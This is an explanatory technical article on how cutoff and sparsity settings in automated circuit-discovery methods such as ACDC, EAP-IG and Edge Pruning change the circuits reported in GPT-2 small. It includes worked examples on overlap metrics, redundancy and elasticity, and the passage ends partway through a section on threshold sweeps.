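# How pruning thresholds and sparsity settings change the circuits found in neural networks

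## What a circuit is and where the cutoff enters

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the internal parts of a trained neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. Much of this research concerns circuits, which are small parts of a network's internal wiring that researchers claim produce one specific behaviour, such as picking the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers found the first circuits in language models through slow manual experiments. Since about 2023, they have used algorithms for much of the search, and each algorithm has at least one setting that controls how much of the network to keep. Changing this setting generally changes the circuit, so it is hard to know how much of a published circuit results from the choice of setting rather than from the network itself.

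### The network as a graph

Most of the studies use transformers, the design behind current language models, and most often GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by today's standards, so researchers can test its parts one at a time. The model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each of its 12 layers contains 12 attention heads (144 in total), which move information between token positions, and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately.

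*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a set of components that share a running total, the residual stream. The stream starts as the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input token. Every attention head and MLP block reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A head in layer 10 can therefore read what a head in layer 2 wrote without any layer in between relaying it.

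This is why the computational graph has so many edges. Its nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, plus the input and the output, and an edge runs from each node to every node that can read its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Each head has three inputs, the query, key and value, and each input counts as its own destination. The query and key determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Heads in the first layer can read only the embedding, and every further layer adds 13 sources. Over all 12 layers, the total consists of 31,320 edges into the heads, 1,014 into the MLP blocks and 157 into the output.

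Other definitions of the graph give different totals. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) counts 10,296 edges in the same model, the number obtained by ignoring the query/key/value split and counting only edges from heads and MLP blocks into heads. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every token position its own copy of each node, which produces roughly 590,000 edges on a common task. A circuit with "1% of the edges" has about 325 edges in the earlier graph, 100 in the 10,296-edge graph and 5,900 in the position-aware graph, so percentages from papers with different graphs are not comparable.

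### Two tasks, and what patching does to them

Circuit researchers pick a narrow task, and two tasks appear in most of the literature. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced a circuit for the first, indirect object identification (IOI). In a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The second task, Greater-Than, comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). Its prompts look like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit ending above 32 is valid.

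Each prompt has a corrupted version that keeps the form of the sentence but removes the information needed for the task. For IOI, one can change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. For Greater-Than, one changes the last two digits of the start year to 01.

Patching uses these pairs to measure what a component does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model. The first run takes the clean prompt and stores every activation (the numbers each component outputs). The second does the same for the corrupted prompt. The third repeats one of these runs with a single activation swapped in from the other. If swapping a corrupted activation into the clean run makes the preference for "Mary" collapse, that component carried something needed for the task. Patching an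 edge is more targeted: one later component receives the corrupted value while all the others still receive the clean one.

To test a whole circuit, researchers run the model on the clean prompt and corrupt every edge outside the circuit. In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the input to a node v becomes

Σ [ iₑ · z_u + (1 − iₑ) · z′_u ],

where the sum runs over all edges e from an earlier node u to v. The value iₑ is 1 if the circuit contains the edge and 0 if it does not, z_u is the output of u in the current run, and z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary clean run, and with none it is the corrupted run. A circuit of 300 edges has to do its work while some 32,000 others carry the wrong information.

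Swapping in a value from another input is one kind of ablation, resample ablation. There are two other common kinds, and they delete different things:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. This also destroys any constant signal that later components rely on, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. It removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. For IOI, Wang's group averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

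Resample ablation resembles mean ablation in this respect, since whatever the clean and corrupted prompts have in common survives the swap.

The choice of ablation method changes the task a circuit has to perform. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that under zero ablation, an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit has to include the components that determine that a name should come next. Under mean ablation, that information is preserved because it is constant across prompts, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Two groups using the same cutoff could therefore each report "the IOI circuit" but describe solutions to different problems.

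### Measuring faithfulness

A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model when everything else is ablated. There are several ways to measure faithfulness.

The logit difference suits tasks with one right and one wrong answer. A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate token before converting scores to probabilities. On IOI, the difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. The circuit of Wang and colleagues falls 0.46 short of that, recovering 87%. Greater-Than has many right answers, so Hanna, Liu and Variengien add up the probability on valid years and subtract the probability on invalid ones. Their circuit recovers 89.5% of the model's score. To compare tasks, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov rescale such scores as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's score and b and b′ are the full model's scores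 on clean and corrupted prompts.

KL divergence compares the circuit's whole probability distribution over next tokens with the model's. It is zero when the two match exactly and grows as they diverge. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses it because it needs no list of right answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) reports circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the model's.

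These measures can give different results. Circuit error does not measure confidence, so a circuit that picks the same token as the model with much less certainty gets a perfect score. Logit difference compares only two tokens, and the circuit's value can exceed the model's. When Miller and colleagues re-tested the IOI circuit by ablating edges at specific token positions, arguably the fairest test of the original hypothesis, the median recovery was well above 100%. They also found that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A faithfulness figure of 87% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation, metric and averaging method produced it.

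### Where the settings enter

Automated discovery has three steps. The algorithm scores the edges, selects a subgraph, and then someone evaluates the subgraph's faithfulness. Méloux and colleagues write the middle step as

C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ).

Here Ŝ(e) is the estimated importance of edge e, averaged over a set of prompts. A is the selection rule, Λ stands for its settings, and C is the resulting circuit.

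Each edge has a score on a continuous scale, but a circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out. The threshold or sparsity setting determines which edges are included. For example, if five edges have scores of 0.90, 0.40, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.01, a cutoff of 0.10 keeps three of them and a cutoff of 0.08 keeps four, even though the model, prompts and scores are the same. Choices about data, metric and ablation also affect the circuit, but they do so earlier, by changing the scores. Some methods don't fully separate scoring from selection. The ACDC algorithm re-tests the network after each removal, so its cutoff τ also affects later scores, and some other methods build a sparsity penalty into the search itself.

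Evaluating faithfulness doesn't determine the right cutoff, because the full network is always perfectly faithful to itself. Hanna and colleagues expect larger circuits to be more faithful but harder to interpret, and they aim for 1–2% of the edges (roughly 325 to 650) and at least 85% of the model's performance. This target is a sensible convention, but the Greater-Than circuit that Conmy and colleagues report has only 68 edges, about 0.2%. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing discovery methods, avoids the choice by averaging faithfulness over many circuit sizes. That works for ranking methods, but a researcher who wants to describe one circuit still has to choose a cutoff.

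### What a circuit paper may be claiming

How much a change of cutoff matters depends on the claim. A paper may claim that these exact edges matter, that these components matter, or that the model uses a particular algorithm, and many papers make more than one of these claims. The IOI work names 26 attention heads in seven classes, which is a claim about components. It also proposes an algorithm in which the model finds the names in the sentence, removes the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. In the algorithm proposed for Greater-Than, attention heads pick up the start year and pass it to the MLP blocks of the last four layers, which raise the probability of later years.

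If a stricter cutoff removes one edge into a head, the claim about exact edges changes, but the head stays in the circuit as long as it keeps a path from the input to the output. The algorithm may stay the same even without that head if another does the same job. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads they had identified as copying the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They also built a simpler circuit without these backups or the heads that push against the right answer. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, so faithfulness alone could not determine which one to report.

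A claim about an algorithm also needs evidence beyond a list of edges, such as what each head attends to and what it writes into the residual stream. The test should also fit the claim, but often it doesn't. Miller and colleagues note that the IOI paper specified its circuit by edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a related practice, which they call source-level evaluation, where the test keeps all of a node's outgoing edges if at least one of them was selected. The tested circuit is then larger than the one in the paper, so a good score provides little evidence about the exact edges.

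### Reading overlap figures

Most studies compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, which some papers call intersection over union. It is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits. If two circuits of equal size have an index of 0.5, each shares two thirds of its edges with the other, so the index can make circuits look less similar than a plain percentage would.

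The index also has a chance level, which depends heavily on circuit size. Suppose a graph has N edges and two circuits each keep any given edge with probability p, independently. An edge lands in both circuits with probability p², and in at least one with probability 2p − p². So the circuits share about Np² edges out of N(2p − p²), and the ratio is

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

Here the average of the ratio equals the ratio of the averages, which is not usually true. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, for ecologists comparing which species live on which islands. Their formula also covers unequal shares p and q, for which the chance level is pq/(p + q − pq).

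For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small this gives:

| Share of edges kept (p) | Edges in each circuit | Edges shared by chance | Chance Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1,300 | 52 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 9,747 | 2,924 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 22,744 | 15,921 | 0.54 |

An index of 0.55 is 27 times the chance level for circuits that keep 4% of the edges, but almost exactly the chance level for circuits that keep 70%.

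The formula probably understates the overlap between real but unrelated circuits, because it treats all edges as equally likely to be chosen. If some edges score highly on almost any task, both circuits will tend to include them, which raises the expected number of shared edges above Np². An index somewhat over p/(2 − p) is therefore weak evidence of a common mechanism.

Differences in circuit size lower the index. If a looser cutoff doubles a circuit's size and keeps every original edge, the index is only 0.5. A low index between two cutoffs may therefore reflect growth alone, so it should be reported with the sizes of both circuits.

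## How selection rules turn scores into a circuit

Automated discovery methods pick edges in three main ways. A search method removes edges one at a time and checks the damage after each removal. A scoring method rates every edge and keeps the highest-rated ones. A mask method trains an adjustable weight for each edge and keeps the edges whose weights end up near 1. All three are still in use. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present a software library with thirteen discovery algorithms, ten of which are variants of edge scoring. They recommend a scoring method called EAP-IG as the default.

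These methods react differently when someone changes their settings. Much of the difference follows from the algorithms alone, before anyone runs an experiment.

### ACDC: removing one edge at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph G and prunes a working copy H. It visits the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node v, it goes through the parents of v, meaning every earlier node w with an edge into v, and does the following:

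1. Take the edge from w to v out of H, which gives H_new. Node v now receives w's output on the corrupted prompt.
2. Run H_new on the task prompts and compute D(G||H_new), the average KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's.
3. If D(G||H_new) − D(G||H) < τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

A larger τ therefore means a smaller circuit. The order of the parents is a second setting, though papers rarely discuss it. Conmy and colleagues go from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from the highest-numbered head to the lowest. On one task, where a small model continues a repeated sequence, they got better results by taking the heads in ascending order instead. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so the order of heads within a layer has nothing to do with how the model works.

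The test in step 3 compares H_new with the current H rather than with the full model, so small losses can add up. D(G||H) starts at zero, because H starts as a copy of G, and each deletion adds less than τ. The finished circuit's divergence is therefore less than τ times the number of deleted edges, but this bound is usually too loose to be useful. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a four-layer model that fills in argument names in Python documentation (the docstring task). With τ = 0.095, ACDC deleted 1,343 of 1,377 edges, which gives a bound of about 128, but the measured divergence was 1.2. The value of τ is a poor guide to how faithful the final circuit is, so researchers have to measure faithfulness separately.

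Seth and colleagues describe the test differently. In their summary, ACDC deletes an edge whenever the metric stays within a tolerance of its full-model value, which would limit the total loss. Suppose 100 edges each add 0.004 to the divergence, independently of one another. The step-by-step test with τ = 0.005 would remove all 100 and raise the divergence to 0.4, while a total limit of 0.005 would allow only the first removal. Anyone comparing cutoffs across two code bases should check which test each one implements.

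The metric also affects how much the order matters. KL divergence can't fall below zero, but a circuit's logit difference can be above or below the model's. In an early version of ACDC that used logit difference on the IOI task, Conmy and colleagues saw the value range from 1.5 to 5.0 in a single run. If the aim is to match the model's logit difference, a component that helps the task looks dispensable while the circuit's value is too high and essential while it is too low, so whether the algorithm keeps the component depends on when it tests it.

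### Two edges that back each other up

Redundancy causes a similar problem even with KL divergence. Suppose edges A and B carry nearly the same information, so the model works almost as well with only one of them. Removing A alone raises KL divergence by 0.03, removing B alone raises it by 0.01, and removing both raises it by 1.0.

Suppose ACDC tests A first. At τ = 0.05, removing A raises the divergence by 0.03, which is below the cutoff, so ACDC removes A. Removing B would then raise the divergence from 0.03 to 1.0, an increase of 0.97, so B stays. At τ = 0.02, the 0.03 increase from removing A is above the cutoff, so A stays. Removing B then raises the divergence by only 0.01, so ACDC removes B. At τ = 0.005, both stay.

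The table compares this with the other visiting order and with a simpler rule that measures each edge's removal effect once, in the intact network, and keeps the edges that reach the cutoff.

| Cutoff | ACDC, A first | ACDC, B first | One-at-a-time scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | {B} | {A} | {} |
| 0.02 | {A} | {A} | {A} |
| 0.005 | {A, B} | {A, B} | {A, B} |

When ACDC tests A first, lowering τ from 0.05 to 0.02 replaces the whole circuit, even though the model is unchanged and both circuits are faithful (with divergences of 0.03 and 0.01). When it tests B first, the change has no effect. One-at-a-time scores never swap one edge for the other, but at τ = 0.05 they give an empty circuit with a divergence of 1.0, because each edge scores low when the other compensates for its removal. ACDC re-tests the network after each deletion, which lets it detect redundancy but also makes its result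 depend on the order of testing.

This kind of redundancy occurs in real models, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit show. Conmy and colleagues also built a one-layer toy transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output, which they call an OR gate. On this model, ACDC deleted the first head it visited and kept the second.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalises the point by describing circuits as combinations of OR gates, AND gates (which need all their inputs) and ADDER gates (which sum them). It argues that methods which corrupt edges in an otherwise clean run can't fully recover OR gates. A circuit that aims only to be faithful and as small as possible needs just one edge from each OR gate, so {A} and {B} are both acceptable answers to the two-edge problem, but neither is complete. A complete circuit leaves out nothing the model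 uses, so it needs every edge of each OR and ADDER gate. The paper's smallest complete circuit has all of those edges and only one from each AND gate. A researcher who reports {B} can say that B is enough for the behaviour, but not that the model ignores A.

### What one-at-a-time removal can guarantee

One might hope that a careful enough search would settle on the single smallest circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how far short of this a removal search can fall. They assume a fixed test that any circuit either passes or fails, such as a KL divergence below some limit, and define four grades of minimality for circuits that pass:

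- Quasi-minimal: there is at least one element whose removal makes the circuit fail.
- Locally minimal: removing any single element makes it fail.
- Subset-minimal: removing any group of elements makes it fail.
- Cardinally minimal: no smaller circuit anywhere in the network passes.

A single pass through the elements, in any order, guarantees only that the search visits a quasi-minimal circuit. Repeating the pass until no more elements can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of tests can grow with the square of the number of elements. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so this could take on the order of a billion tests in the worst case.

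Their toy example shows how weak local minimality can be. Six components each compute a function of two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the network combines their outputs with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component v₁ outputs x₂. Both v₂ and v₃ output x₁, both v₄ and v₅ output x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ always outputs 0. The equal pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

A search that removes one component at a time can drop v₆ but then can't remove anything else. Removing v₂ leaves v₃ with nothing to cancel it, removing any other paired component likewise leaves its partner uncancelled, and removing v₁ removes the answer. The resulting circuit has five components, although v₁ alone reproduces the network exactly. So does the pair v₂ and v₄, which doesn't include v₁. Both of these smaller circuits are subset-minimal, so a circuit can be exact and have no unnecessary components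 without being the only such circuit.

In this example, every visiting order ends with the same five components, four of which are unnecessary. A researcher who varied the order to check for robustness would see perfect agreement, so a stable result is not necessarily a minimal one. Components in real networks don't cancel this neatly, and the example doesn't show how often searches get stuck in practice.

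### EAP and EAP-IG: scoring every edge

ACDC is slow because it runs the model for every edge, and it has to start again for each new τ. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, timed one ACDC run on 200 IOI prompts at 18,783 seconds, more than five hours. Edge attribution patching (EAP) took 21 seconds on the same prompts.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced EAP. It replaces the actual removal of each edge with an estimate. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

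(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L.

Here z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and L is a loss, such as the negative of the logit difference. The gradient ∇_v L measures how quickly the loss changes as the input to v changes. The product estimates how much the loss would change if v received u's corrupted output, assuming the loss changes at a constant rate. For each prompt pair, two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges. The method then averages each edge's scores over many pairs.

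The assumption of a constant rate is a strong one. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the effects of real patching and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27). EAP's estimates were typically about twice the true effect. The method also fails with KL divergence as the loss. The divergence between the model and itself is zero, its minimum, so all the gradients there are zero and every edge gets a score of 0.

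EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from Hanna and colleagues, measures the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt and takes the average:

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), with k running from 1 to m.

Here x and x′ are the embeddings of the two prompts, and with m = 1 the formula is the same as EAP. Hanna's group uses m = 5, which makes most of the points blends of the two prompts. The gradient of the KL divergence isn't zero at these blends, so KL works as a loss again.

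Selection depends only on the order of the scores. EAP-IG's scores correlate with those from real patching at above 0.8 on each task in the study, a stronger correlation than EAP's. But EAP-IG's ranking is closer than EAP's to the real-patching ranking only among roughly the top 50 edges. A circuit with 1% of GPT-2 small's edges has about 325, so its cutoff falls where EAP-IG's ranking is generally no more accurate than EAP's.

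Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identify one reason the ranking can go wrong. EAP-IG gives every point on the path the same weight, although an activation may change very little in one part of the path and a lot in another. Their alternative, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step. They prove that when a quantity is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by their true effects, while EAP-IG can fail to.

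For example, suppose an input x goes from 0 to 1. One branch has activation x and contributes the square of its activation. The other has activation x² and contributes 1.2 times the square of its activation. The true effects are 1 and 1.2, so the second branch matters more. With many steps, CEAP's scores are 1 and 1.2, while EAP-IG's are 1 and 0.8. If only one branch can be kept, ranking by EAP-IG scores would select the wrong one. Changing the scoring formula can therefore change the circuit even when the edge budget stays the same.

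### Top-n and greedy selection

Syed and colleagues sort edges by absolute score and keep the top n. These edges may not all connect, and an edge contributes nothing unless it lies on a path from the input to the output. After selection, researchers therefore prune the edges that aren't on such a path.

Suppose a network has only two routes from input to output. One has two edges that score 5 each, and the other has three edges that score 6 each. With n = 2, the top edges are two of the three on the longer route. They don't form a complete path, so pruning deletes both and the circuit is empty. With n = 3, the circuit is the whole longer route.

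On subject–verb agreement, a task where the model picks "is" or "are" to match a noun, Hanna and colleagues found that pruning removed every edge from EAP's circuits when the edge budget n was 100 or 200, and left 807 edges when n was 1,000. The final circuit may therefore be much smaller than the edge budget, so papers should report both.

Hanna and colleagues use a greedy rule instead, because it gave more faithful circuits. It starts from the output node. At each of n steps, it adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit, along with that edge's source node. Every edge in the circuit then has a route to the output, but some may have no route from the input and need pruning. In the example above, the greedy rule with n = 2 also starts along the longer route and has no edges left after pruning. The two rules can pick different edges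 from the same scores, because the greedy rule can't add a high-scoring edge early in the network until the node that edge leads into is in the circuit.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried to improve on the greedy rule. They used integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find the connected set of at most n edges with the highest total score. In the example, this picks the two-edge route at n = 2 and the three-edge route at n = 3. This avoids the empty circuit, but raising n from 2 to 3 replaces both edges in the circuit.

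The optimiser also helped less than one might expect. Nikankin and colleagues measured how far each method's faithfulness strayed from the ideal value of 1 across circuit sizes. On IOI, the optimiser reduced this gap from 0.0411 to 0.0370 with GPT-2 small, but increased it from 0.0564 to 0.0646 with the larger Gemma-2 2B. In early experiments, the optimiser found sets with much higher total scores, but the circuits were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the scores themselves are the weak point, which seems right given how loosely scores track real patching effects.

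The sign of the scores mattered more in that experiment. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute value to keep those that work against the right answer, since these are part of what the model does. Ranking by signed score drops them and gives a circuit that performs better but may leave out part of the mechanism. Nikankin's group tried a compromise that gives a fixed share of the budget to the edges with the highest positive scores and fills the rest by absolute value. Combined with the greedy rule, it reduced the gap on IOI with GPT-2 small to 0.0221, a much bigger improvement than the optimiser's. However, the best share differed between models and tasks, so it is another setting to tune.

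### Nested circuits and containment

When the scores stay fixed and only the cutoff changes, the circuits are nested. Any edge that clears a strict cutoff also clears a looser one, so the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one. Top-n selection also produces nested circuits. The greedy rule does too, because a run with n = 400 begins with the same 200 steps as a run with n = 200 (ties aside). Pruning preserves the nesting, since any path from input to output in the smaller circuit also exists in the larger one.

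For nested circuits, the Jaccard index is the smaller circuit's size divided by the larger's, so it reflects only growth. Circuits that have swapped edges can have the same index, so it helps to also report containment, the number of shared edges divided by the size of the smaller circuit.

| Circuit sizes | Shared edges | Jaccard index | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 400 | 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
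| 300 and 300 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 200 and 400 | 150 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

In the first row, the larger circuit adds 200 edges and drops none. In the second, each circuit has 100 edges that the other lacks. In the third, the larger circuit both adds and drops edges, and containment shows that a quarter of the smaller circuit is missing from it.

Containment also has a chance level. If the larger circuit keeps a share q of all edges, a random smaller circuit will have a containment of about q. In GPT-2 small, this is only 0.01 if the larger circuit has 400 edges, but 0.7 if it keeps 70% of the graph. Hanna and colleagues saw this effect when they compared circuits for different tasks using recall, which divides the number of shared edges by the size of one chosen circuit. Their largest circuit, for naming the category a word belongs to, covered large parts of many others. Some pairs of tasks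 looked more alike by recall than they did when the researchers ran one task's circuit on the other task.

With a fixed list of scores, the containment between two cutoffs is always 1.00, whatever the model, so it isn't evidence that an EAP-IG circuit is robust. ACDC doesn't guarantee containment, so the same figure would be a real finding there. In the two-edge example with A first, for instance, the containment between τ = 0.05 and τ = 0.02 is zero.

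### Learned masks

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, finds a circuit by training a mask z between 0 and 1 for each edge while leaving the model's weights fixed. Each edge passes on z · (clean output) + (1 − z) · (corrupted output). When every mask is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary test of a circuit's faithfulness. Values in between let gradient descent adjust the masks gradually.

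The masks have to end up close to 0 or 1, and for this the method draws them from what is known as a hard-concrete distribution. For each edge it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

q = σ((1/β) · log(u/(1 − u)) + log α),
z = min(1, max(0, 1.2q − 0.1)).

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and log α is the value that training adjusts. A high log α makes the edge likely to be present. The second line stretches q slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and clips the result back to it, so q below 1/12 gives a mask of exactly 0 and q above 11/12 gives exactly 1.

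Training minimises the KL divergence between the masked model and the full one, plus a term that controls sparsity:

λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Here s is the current sparsity (the share of edges removed) and t is the target sparsity. While gradient descent lowers the total loss, the method adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the sparsity term counts more heavily the longer the circuit misses its target. This is a Lagrangian method, a standard way to impose a constraint during optimisation. In the GPT-2 small experiments, the target rises steadily from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps.

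Runs usually end at a sparsity slightly below the final target t, so Bhaskar and colleagues advise setting t above 1, a sparsity no circuit can reach, and went up to 1.1 on GPT-2 small. The method also masks nodes, because it had trouble reaching high sparsity with edge masks alone. An edge survives only if its own mask and its source node's mask both survive. The node masks have a separate target of around 0.7, which the researchers chose after a few pilot runs.

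The last step rounds each mask to 0 or 1. The paper's main text gives 0.5 as an example of a rounding cutoff, but the code computes the cutoff from the masks. It takes the average of all the masks as the share to keep, then searches for the cutoff that keeps that share. This cutoff usually lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A reimplementation that rounds the same trained masks at 0.5 could therefore produce a circuit of a different size.

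Rounding one set of trained masks at different cutoffs gives nested circuits, as with any fixed list of scores. Training again with a different target t may not, because each mask's best value depends on all the others. Even training again with the same t can produce a different circuit. Bhaskar's group ran the method with 12 random starting points on each of three tasks. Sparsity and faithfulness were nearly identical across runs, but the Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. For two circuits of equal size, between a fifth and a third of each circuit's edges are then missing from the other. If changing t alters the circuit by that amount, the difference may be due only to variation between training runs.

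Subnetwork Probing, an older method that Conmy and colleagues adapted for circuit discovery, also learns masks, but over components rather than edges. Its sparsity setting is a fixed penalty weight, λ, instead of a target. Roughly, it searches for the circuit C that minimises D + λ|C|, where D is the KL divergence and |C| is the number of components, so each component adds λ to the total. The user sets λ and finds out the circuit's size afterwards, and there is no obvious scale for choosing λ. Conmy's group used 32 values between 0.01 and 250.

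If the training found the exact minimum each time, a higher price could never give a larger circuit. Let C₁ be the best circuit at price λ₁ and C₂ the best at a higher price λ₂. Since each is at least as good as the other at its own price,

D₁ + λ₁|C₁| ≤ D₂ + λ₁|C₂| and D₂ + λ₂|C₂| ≤ D₁ + λ₂|C₁|.

Adding the two and cancelling D₁ and D₂ gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(|C₂| − |C₁|) ≤ 0, so C₂ can't be larger than C₁.

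Raising λ can select a completely different circuit, however. Suppose components P and Q together reproduce the model exactly, a third component R does so with a divergence of 0.1, and with neither the pair nor R the divergence is 1. Below λ = 0.1, the best circuit is {P, Q}. Between 0.1 and 0.9, it is {R}, which is smaller but shares no components with {P, Q}.

In the earlier two-edge example, a penalty would keep both A and B for any λ below 0.01, only A between 0.01 and 0.99, and neither above 0.99. It would never return {B}, because it compares whole circuits rather than visiting edges in order. Training only approximates the minimum of the penalized objective, so this advantage over ACDC may be smaller in practice.

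### Scores near the cutoff, and elasticity

If the list of scores is fixed, moving the cutoff adds or removes one edge for each score it crosses. In the earlier example with scores of 0.90, 0.40, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.01, moving the cutoff from 0.10 to 0.08 added an edge, but moving it from 0.30 to 0.20 would change nothing. The circuit is therefore less sensitive to small changes in the cutoff when the cutoff is in a wide gap between scores than when many scores are close to it.

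In real networks, most scores are close to zero. Syed and colleagues plotted EAP's scores for IOI and found only six edges beyond ±0.25 that were not in the manually found circuit. Lowering a high cutoff therefore adds few edges at first, and more as it approaches zero.

The number of edges a move adds doesn't say much on its own, since 50 extra edges matter more to a circuit of 100 than to one of 5,000. Elasticity corrects for this by comparing percentages. If N(t) is the number of edges at cutoff t, the elasticity is

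E = (dN/dt) · (t/N).

An elasticity of −2 means that raising the cutoff by 1% shrinks the circuit by about 2%. If cutoffs t₁ and t₂ leave N₁ and N₂ edges, the average elasticity between them is ln(N₂/N₁) / ln(t₂/t₁). On the docstring task, ACDC kept 258 edges at τ = 0.005 and 34 at τ = 0.095, which gives ln(34/258) / ln(19), or about −0.7. The circuit lost 87% of its edges, but over a 19-fold increase in τ, so each 1% increase shrank it by about 0.7% on average. Two points aren't enough to tell whether the loss was gradual or came in a few sudden drops.

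Mechanistic Validity's *D09 — Generalization Gap*, a web page on testing how robust circuits are, uses the same formula and offers a rule of thumb: with a sensitivity above 2.0, the circuit's boundary is arbitrary. (Elasticity is normally negative here, so the rule presumably refers to its size without the sign.)

A general limit of 2.0 is hard to justify, because elasticity depends on the overall shape of the score distribution as well as on how clear the boundary is. If N(t) falls off exponentially, the elasticity is −ln(N₀/N), where N₀ is the total number of edges. Every circuit that keeps 1% of the edges then has an elasticity of −4.6, and the rule would reject any circuit that keeps less than about 14%. If N(t) is proportional to 1/t, the elasticity is −1 everywhere and the rule would accept every circuit. Neither distribution has a natural gap at which to cut. Plotting N against t and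 looking for a flat stretch is probably more informative.

Crowding also matters when the cutoff is fixed but the scores are noisy. Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on ten samples of data for the same task. On IOI with GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges with non-negligible scores had scores that were positive in some samples and negative in others. An edge whose score is closer to the cutoff than its typical error may be in the circuit in one run and out in the next. This is easy to miss with an edge budget, because each edge that enters replaces another and the circuit stays the same size. Elasticity doesn't measure this instability, but the difference between the last score kept and the first one dropped gives some idea of the risk.

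ACDC has no fixed list of scores, so one borderline decision can change the outcome of every later test. In the two-edge example with A tested first, B's score is 0.97 if A's score of 0.03 falls below τ, and 0.01 if it falls above. The circuit's size may not reflect this change. The circuit has one edge throughout the range from τ = 0.05 to τ = 0.02, so its elasticity is zero, but that edge is B at τ = 0.05 and A at τ = 0.02.

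## Threshold sweeps on models whose circuit is thought to be known

Researchers can judge a cutoff by running the search on a model whose circuit they already know and counting the mistakes. For some models, such as GPT-2 small on IOI, people worked out a circuit by hand, and it serves as the reference. For others, researchers built the network to run a known program, so they know the circuit from how they built it.

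### Scoring a sweep against a reference

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues swept the threshold τ in ACDC, the penalty λ in Subnetwork Probing, and the number of components k in Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which ranks components by a gradient-based score and keeps the top k. Three of their five tasks, IOI, Greater-Than and docstring, have reference circuits that researchers found by hand. The other two use tiny transformers made with Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights. One program, xproportion, computes the share of items so far that are "x", and the other reverses a list.

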